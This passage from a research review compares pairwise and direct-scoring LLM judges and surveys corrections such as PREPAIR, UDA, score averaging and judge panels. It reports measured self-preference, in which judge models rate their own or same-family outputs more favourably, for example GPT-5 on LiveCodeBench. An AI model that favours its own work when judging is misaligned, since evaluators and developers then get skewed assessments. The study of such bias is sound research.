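Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ is the severity of judge $r$, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score well on quality $d$, and $\tau_c$ is how hard it is to move from score $c$ to the next one. A judge whose severity is 1 unit lower than another's has about 2.7 times the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores. Because $\rho_r$ applies equally to every summary, severity matters mainly when an evaluator uses a pass mark, combines scores from different judges, or replaces the judge partway through a project.

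### Better ordering or better-placed scores?

Huang and Zhou used their set of papers to find out why comparison often looks more accurate. Alongside the separate scores, GPT-4o-mini made 1,160 comparisons between the papers, which the researchers converted into Elo ratings. They rescaled these ratings to run from 1 to 10 and counted a score of at least 6 as an acceptance, for both the judge and the human reviewers.

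Separate scoring and pairwise comparison ranked the papers about equally well. Their rank correlations with the reviewers' scores were 0.42 and 0.41, respectively. But separate scoring rejected only 4% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while pairwise comparison rejected 66%. GPT-4o-mini gave a 7 to one paper that had received a 1 from all three reviewers.

To learn whether the separate scores were in the wrong order or just too high, Huang and Zhou recalibrated both methods. They did this on all 8,655 scored submissions that the authors had not withdrawn:

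1. Find the share of papers that the reviewers scored below 6. It was 59.5%.
2. Give each method its own cut, placed so that the method also rejects about 59.5% of the papers. For the separate scores, which were averages of three runs, the cut was 7.67.
3. Leave the order of the papers exactly as it was.
4. Measure each method's agreement with the reviewers again.

Suppose reviewers reject six papers out of ten, and a judge gives six papers a 7 and four papers an 8. Rejecting papers that score below 6 rejects none of them, while raising the cutoff to 8 rejects the six that scored 7. The same scores therefore lead to different decisions depending on the cutoff.

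The table reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It also includes an equal-budget test on the smaller set, in which each method used five calls per paper.

| Papers | Method | Calls per paper | Kappa with a cut at 6 | Kappa after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 232 | One score | 1 | 0.046 | 0.288 |
| 232 | Average of five scores | 5 | 0.046 | 0.296 |
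| 232 | Comparisons | 5 | 0.267 | 0.225 |
| 8,655 | Average of three scores | 3 | 0.004 | 0.112 |
| 8,655 | Comparisons | 12.5 | 0.076 | 0.079 |

With a cutoff of 6, pairwise comparison did far better than direct scoring. After recalibration, direct scoring did better. On the full set, it needed about a quarter as many calls, and its advantage was small but statistically significant, at 0.032 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.058). Averaging five scores improved the ordering, raising the correlation from 0.40 to 0.48, but did not improve agreement at the original cutoff because all the scores were still too high.

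Comparison therefore did better because of where its scores fell on the scale, which was partly a result of the researchers stretching the ratings to span 1 to 10. Stretching any set of ratings this way puts some papers near the bottom, however lenient the judge is.

Even after recalibration, the judge's kappa was 0.112, which is close to chance, and neither method was more accurate on the full set than rejecting every paper. The control also uses the true rejection rate, which an evaluator would normally have to estimate from a sample with human verdicts. The full-scale result comes from a single older judge. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-oss-120B ordered the 232 papers poorly by either method.

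The finding that pairwise comparison and separate scoring order papers equally well depends on the sample. On the 126 papers for which Huang and Zhou could analyse citations, pairwise comparison correlated better with the reviewers' scores (0.35, against 0.29 for separate scoring).

Another of their tests comes closer to isolating the effect of seeing other papers. When GPT-4o-mini scored papers in random groups of five, it used more of the scale, and the share of scores between 6 and 8 fell from 97% to 68%. Its ordering of the papers did not improve, as its correlation with the reviewers was 0.39, no higher than when it scored papers separately.

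### What this means for other claims

The control casts doubt on claims that comparison is more accurate if those claims rely on a fixed pass mark or on the distance between a judge's scores and human scores. A lenient judge does badly on both measures even if it ranks the answers perfectly. Before attributing higher accuracy to comparison, a study should set a separate pass mark for each format, using answers outside the test set.

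Recalibration cannot explain results that depend only on which answer scored higher, because moving the cutoff does not change the order of the scores. The 2023 summary rankings and GPT-4o's results on RewardBench and MT-Bench are of this kind, though ties and unequal budgets could have distorted them. GPT-4o's advantage in the tests by Wang and colleagues persisted with finer scores, so it is better evidence for pairwise comparison than the original 2023 gap.

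Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that adjusting the scores was not enough, but this doesn't contradict the peer-review result. They measured how far the corrected scores were from human ones, not whether comparison would have done better under the same correction. Both studies found large disagreements with people after the adjustment, and a judge can have poor standards in either format.

### Accuracy and robustness

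A format can agree with people more often on average and still be more biased when style and substance conflict, as the reversal between MT-Bench and LLMBar showed. Suppose pairwise comparison is right on 80% of ordinary pairs but only 50% of misleading pairs, in which the worse answer looks better, while separate scoring is right on 75% and 80%. If 100 of 1,000 pairs are misleading, comparison gets 770 right and separate scoring gets 755. With 500 misleading pairs, comparison gets 650 right and separate scoring gets 775. At these rates, separate scoring is more accurate once more than about one pair in seven is misleading.

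The same conflict appears between different ways of comparing. Liu, Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 79.8% to 83.2% on MT-Bench but fell from 84.5% to 78.8% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs when it used Arena-Hard's pairwise prompt instead of a simpler one. Averaged over the 25 open models, a protocol that compared the answers one quality at a time was the best of all 15 protocols on MT-Bench but the second worst on the adversarial pairs.

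A high score on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and a format can resist one kind of misleading answer but not another. A confident tone swayed pairwise judges more than judges using absolute scoring, but researchers have found that absolute scoring is more vulnerable to deliberately deceptive answers.

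## Which corrections reduce bias within each format?

An evaluator can reduce some biases without switching formats. One method makes weaker pairwise judges much harder to mislead, and averaging over possible scores makes direct assessment more accurate. Using a panel of judges cut GPT-5's self-preference ratio on code from about 20 to 4. But researchers have tested most corrections only for accuracy or consistency, so their effect on self-preference is largely unknown.

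### Analysing each answer alone before comparing

Judging a pair in both orders cancels a constant position bias, but an answer that merely looks impressive keeps its advantage. PREPAIR, the method by Jeong and colleagues described earlier, targets that advantage by having the judge analyse each answer in a separate call, then compare the two with both analyses in the prompt.

The earlier request for an example of artificial intelligence shows how this helps. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the answers directly, it chose the list of uses for being more comprehensive. When it analysed the list alone, it wrote that the user had asked for a single example, and then chose the robot vacuum cleaner.

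| Judge | LLMBar, pairwise | LLMBar, PREPAIR | LLMBar, separate scores | MT-Bench, pairwise | MT-Bench, PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 80.9% | 82.8% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 87.8% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

On LLMBar's misleading answers, PREPAIR helps the weaker judges most. It helps GPT-4o judge just one more pair correctly out of 319, and both GPT-4 and GPT-4o still do slightly better when they score the answers separately. On MT-Bench's ordinary answers, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 do about 3 points worse with PREPAIR.

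The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 24.48% across six judges, is a relative gain. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rise from 36.1% to 54.2%, for example, counts as a 50% improvement. The average gain is about 11 percentage points, but that may be too high because the paper reports Llama 3.1 8B's plain pairwise accuracy as both 48.6% and 61.4%. Using the higher figure lowers the average gain to about 9 points.

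PREPAIR adds relatively few calls when there are many comparisons, because the judge can reuse its analysis of each answer. Comparing twelve answers in both orders takes 132 calls per prompt, and PREPAIR adds only 12, though it makes the prompts longer. It also combines well with other methods. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 53.9% on LLMBar by first writing its own criteria for each request, and 58.3% when it also used PREPAIR.

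Jeong and colleagues measured accuracy and did not test self-preference. A judge that cannot detect the flaw in its own answer may praise that answer in a separate analysis.

### Adjusting the ratings instead of the verdicts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, leave the pairwise verdicts alone and change how much each one affects the ratings. Their method, Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, targets preferences peculiar to one judge, including self-preference. It starts from the usual Elo formula, which updates answer A's generator after each comparison:

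$$R_A\leftarrow R_A+K\,(s_A-p_A)$$

Here $R_A$ is the generator's rating, and $p_A$ is its chance of winning given the current ratings. The result $s_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the update, normally 32 in this study.

UDA replaces $K$ and $s_A$ with values from a small neural network. The network receives numerical summaries of both answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can detect when the winner resembles the judge's own writing. If two generators have equal ratings, a normal win adds $32\times(1-0.5)=16$ points. If the network returns $K=10$ and $s_A=0.7$ for a suspect verdict, the win adds only $10\times(0.7-0.5)=2$ points.

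The network learns, without human labels, to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges' original ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 450,000 verdicts that ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, gave on their own and each other's answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. They then applied it to 100 new prompts with human preference labels.

On the new prompts, the judges' original ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges. UDA narrowed this range to between 15% below and 4% above. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The training rewards agreement, which partly explains the narrower range, so the correlation with human ratings is better evidence that the ratings improved. However, it covers only ten generators.

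Averaging the ten judges' original ratings did even better, with a correlation of 0.89. UDA is therefore most useful to an evaluator who can get verdicts from only one judge and already has a trained network.

Agreement among judges is a risky target. In one variation, removing the information about the judge's own answer made the judges agree even more closely, but their correlation with humans fell to 0.51, lower than without any correction. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, UDA may reinforce it.

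### Averaging over the possible scores

In direct assessment, a judge assigns a probability to every possible score, but evaluators often keep only the most likely score. Wang and colleagues compared this with taking the probability-weighted average.

Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7, and gives answer B a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the probability-weighted average is 7.6 for A and 8.4 for B, so using the average ranks B higher.

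The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, format, prompt and test set. When judges scored RewardBench answers separately and gave no explanation, using the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Most of this gain comes from breaking ties.

Averaging the possible scores by their probability helps less when the judge is asked to explain its reasoning first. After writing an explanation, the judge usually puts nearly all the probability on one score, so the average adds little information. On RewardBench, dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of averaged scores by 6.5 points across the four judges, compared with 1.4 points for the most likely scores.

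Averaging also helps when a judge compares each pair in both orders. Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench, where it could choose A, B or a tie. Its accuracy was 56.7% when they combined its final verdicts from the two orders, and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities first and then picked the most likely option.

Averaging makes scores less coarse, but it does not remove any preference behind them. In the earlier example, where a judge added 0.2 points to its own answers, rounding hid the bias in 80% of pairs. With unrounded averages, the bias would show in every pair, so a measure based on wins, such as the self-preference ratio, could rise even though the bias had not changed. This is an inference from how the scores work, as Wang and colleagues did not test self-preference.

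Contrastive decoding and shuffled score options have a similar limit in direct assessment. They reduce a judge's preference for certain numbers or positions, but neither targets the judge's preference for its own text.

### Letting several judges vote

A majority vote can correct for a bias that only one judge on a panel has. Pombal and colleagues tested this in rubric-based scoring with five judges from different families, taking the majority verdict on each criterion. For each judge, they divided the rate at which the panel wrongly passed that judge's own failed outputs by the panel's average rate for unrelated generators. The table compares this ratio with the judge's own self-preference ratio.

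| Panel member | LiveCodeBench, judging alone | LiveCodeBench, panel | IFEval, judging alone | IFEval, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell significantly for every member except Qwen3 235B, which had shown no self-preference when judging alone. On IFEval, no single change was statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio fell by 0.37, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 1.49 to a rise of 0.69.

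The panel still passed GPT-5's failed tests about four times as often as those of unrelated generators, although GPT-5 had only one of the five votes. At least two other judges must have made the same mistake each time, so GPT-5's bias toward its own outputs cannot fully explain this. The panel's ratios are lowest for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Maverick, the two members that failed the most tests, which suggests that the ratio depends partly on how hard a generator's mistakes are to spot.

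Voting works best when judges make different mistakes. Suppose five judges each wrongly pass 20% of failed criteria. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{5-k}\approx 5.8\%$$

If judges who are each wrong 20% of the time all make the same mistakes, a panel of them is also wrong 20% of the time. Real panels fall between this case and one in which the judges' mistakes are independent. If every judge wrongly passes the same 10% of failed criteria, the panel's error rate on failed criteria cannot fall below 10%, however many similar judges the evaluator adds.

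Pombal and colleagues tested whether judges make the same mistakes by examining criteria that every generator had failed. The correct verdict was always "no", so judges with unrelated errors should agree only as often as chance predicts. Agreement among the five judges, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench. Both results indicate that the judges tended to pass the same failures, though the IFEval result covers only 60 cases.

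It is less clear which judges make the best panel. Pombal and colleagues conclude from a regression over 2,497 possible panels that including accurate judges matters most. But the regression predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the panel's combined verdict. In the regression, panels with more accurate members have higher average ratios, so it doesn't show that accurate judges make voting more effective.

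### Measuring family preference in a panel

A panel of judges may favour a generator from the same model family as one of the judges. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in pairwise comparison with models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. A judge from each family compared every pair of candidate families in both orders on 194 prompts, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge assessed its own answers.

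The obvious measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. This mixes family preference with quality, because a fair Qwen judge should support Qwen more if Qwen's answers are better. Awuni and colleagues describe the problem by writing judge $j$'s average support for candidate family $c$ as

$$P(j,c)=0.5+b_c+\gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ reflects how strong the candidate is with all judges and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from this particular judge. For family $f$, the obvious measure equals $\frac{4}{3}(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$, so it includes the candidate's strength.

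One correction compares how different judges treat the same candidate, $f$. It takes the support $f$ receives from its own family's judge and subtracts the average support $f$ receives from the other three judges. The strength term cancels, leaving $\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$.

| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Family preference, corrected (points) | Family preference, uncorrected (points) |
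|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | about 6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | about 6 |

Without the correction, the bias measure mostly reflects the quality of the answers, and it correlates at 0.95 with the candidates' strength. This makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look fair. After the correction, all four judges favour their own family, and Qwen and Yi do so equally.

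The remaining preference does not seem to come from answer quality. Adding human labels to the regression left the same-family effect almost unchanged on a subset of pairs where two annotators agreed on the verdict. Familiarity may explain part of the preference, since same-family answers were more predictable to the judges. Adding predictability to the regression reduced the effect by 61%, but this does not prove that familiarity caused it.

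Position bias may make the averages understate family preference. The winner changed with the presentation order in 55.4% of pairs, and these pairs counted as ties. Among pairs with the same winner in both orders, average family preference was 21.1 points, compared with 6.7 overall, but these pairs may differ from the rest in other ways.

The correction makes the measurement more accurate but does not change any verdicts, so an evaluator has to change the panel to reduce the bias itself. Panels in which a single judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different outcome from a balanced panel, with one judge from each family, for 18.5% of pairs. Some of that difference is probably ordinary disagreement, because leaving one family out of the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

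### Setting aside criteria that divide the judges

In rubric-based scoring, disagreement between judges can help identify criteria that invite bias. Pombal and colleagues measured how often pairs of their twelve judges agreed on each IFEval criterion. When they removed the criteria with low agreement, the average self-preference ratio fell. This method needs several judges but no reference verdict, so an evaluator can use it on open-ended tasks.

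Part of the fall is automatic, because if all twelve judges give the same verdict on an output, the judge that wrote it cannot have rated it more favorably than the others did. Filtering also keeps the criteria on which every judge makes the same mistake, since agreement on those is high.

Removing a criterion also changes what the benchmark measures. Judges are likely to disagree on difficult criteria, which may be the ones that separate the best generators. In a medical benchmark, a disputed criterion about emergency care may be too important to discard. Sending disputed criteria to a human reviewer costs more but keeps them in the evaluation.

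### Does reasoning help?

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off. In this mode, the model writes a long chain of reasoning before its verdict. For Qwen3 4B, thinking raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 10.5 points and used about 1.8 times the computation.

They also tested Qwen3 4B for bias by making changes that should not affect its pairwise verdict. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same.

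| Change | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Say that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Name a supposed author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Give an assistant a demographic identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence about an assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Make the worse answer wordier | 73.9% | 83.5% |

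Thinking made the judge more consistent in every test, with the largest gain in the test for wordiness. None of these tests measures self-preference. The author labels included "Qwen3", the judge's own name, but they tested how the judge reacted to a name, not to its own text.

By contrast, more reasoning did not reduce self-preference in the IFEval test by Pombal and colleagues described earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-preference ratio rose, and its family preference ratio rose from 1.10 at the default setting to 1.53 with high reasoning effort.

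Both findings can be true because a judge can be consistent and still favor itself, for example by choosing its own flawed answer in both orders. Reasoning may also prevent more errors on other models' outputs than on the judge's own. If, for example, it lowers the overestimation rate from 30% to 10% for unrelated generators but only from 30% to 16% for the judge's own outputs, the judge becomes more accurate on both, but its self-preference ratio rises from 1 to 1.6.

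Jayarao and colleagues switched thinking on and off in a small pairwise judge, while Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two much larger models that judged one criterion at a time. Neither result shows how reasoning affects self-preference in pairwise comparison.

A brief explanation before the verdict does not reliably replace long reasoning. In Jeong and colleagues' main test on LLMBar, brief explanations lowered pairwise accuracy for four of six judges, with GPT-4o-mini falling from 68.0% to 63.0%. Wang and colleagues found that explanations made severe position bias more common. Most of these judges date from 2024 or earlier and were not built for long reasoning.

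On some tasks, clear criteria can help a judge more than reasoning does. On RewardBench's safety pairs, Qwen3 4B was right 95.3% of the time with written criteria and no thinking, compared with 87.7% with thinking and no criteria. The criteria specified, for example, how to treat an unnecessary refusal.

### Can a corrected pairwise judge match a rubric judge?

None of these studies compares the self-preference of a corrected pairwise judge with that of an uncorrected rubric judge. Pombal and colleagues compared the formats directly, but they corrected the pairwise judges only by swapping the order of the answers. PREPAIR's tests measured accuracy, while UDA's compared pairwise judges with one another and with people. It is therefore unknown whether a correction could close the gap on IFEval.

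Applying PREPAIR to the same IFEval answers would be a good test. If the prompt included the criteria, the separate analysis of each answer would be close to a rubric check, and only the final step would be a comparison. If self-preference were still higher than in rubric-based scoring, the final comparison would be the likely cause. Researchers would need to report the overestimation rates as well as the ratio, since extra ties alone can lower the ratio.
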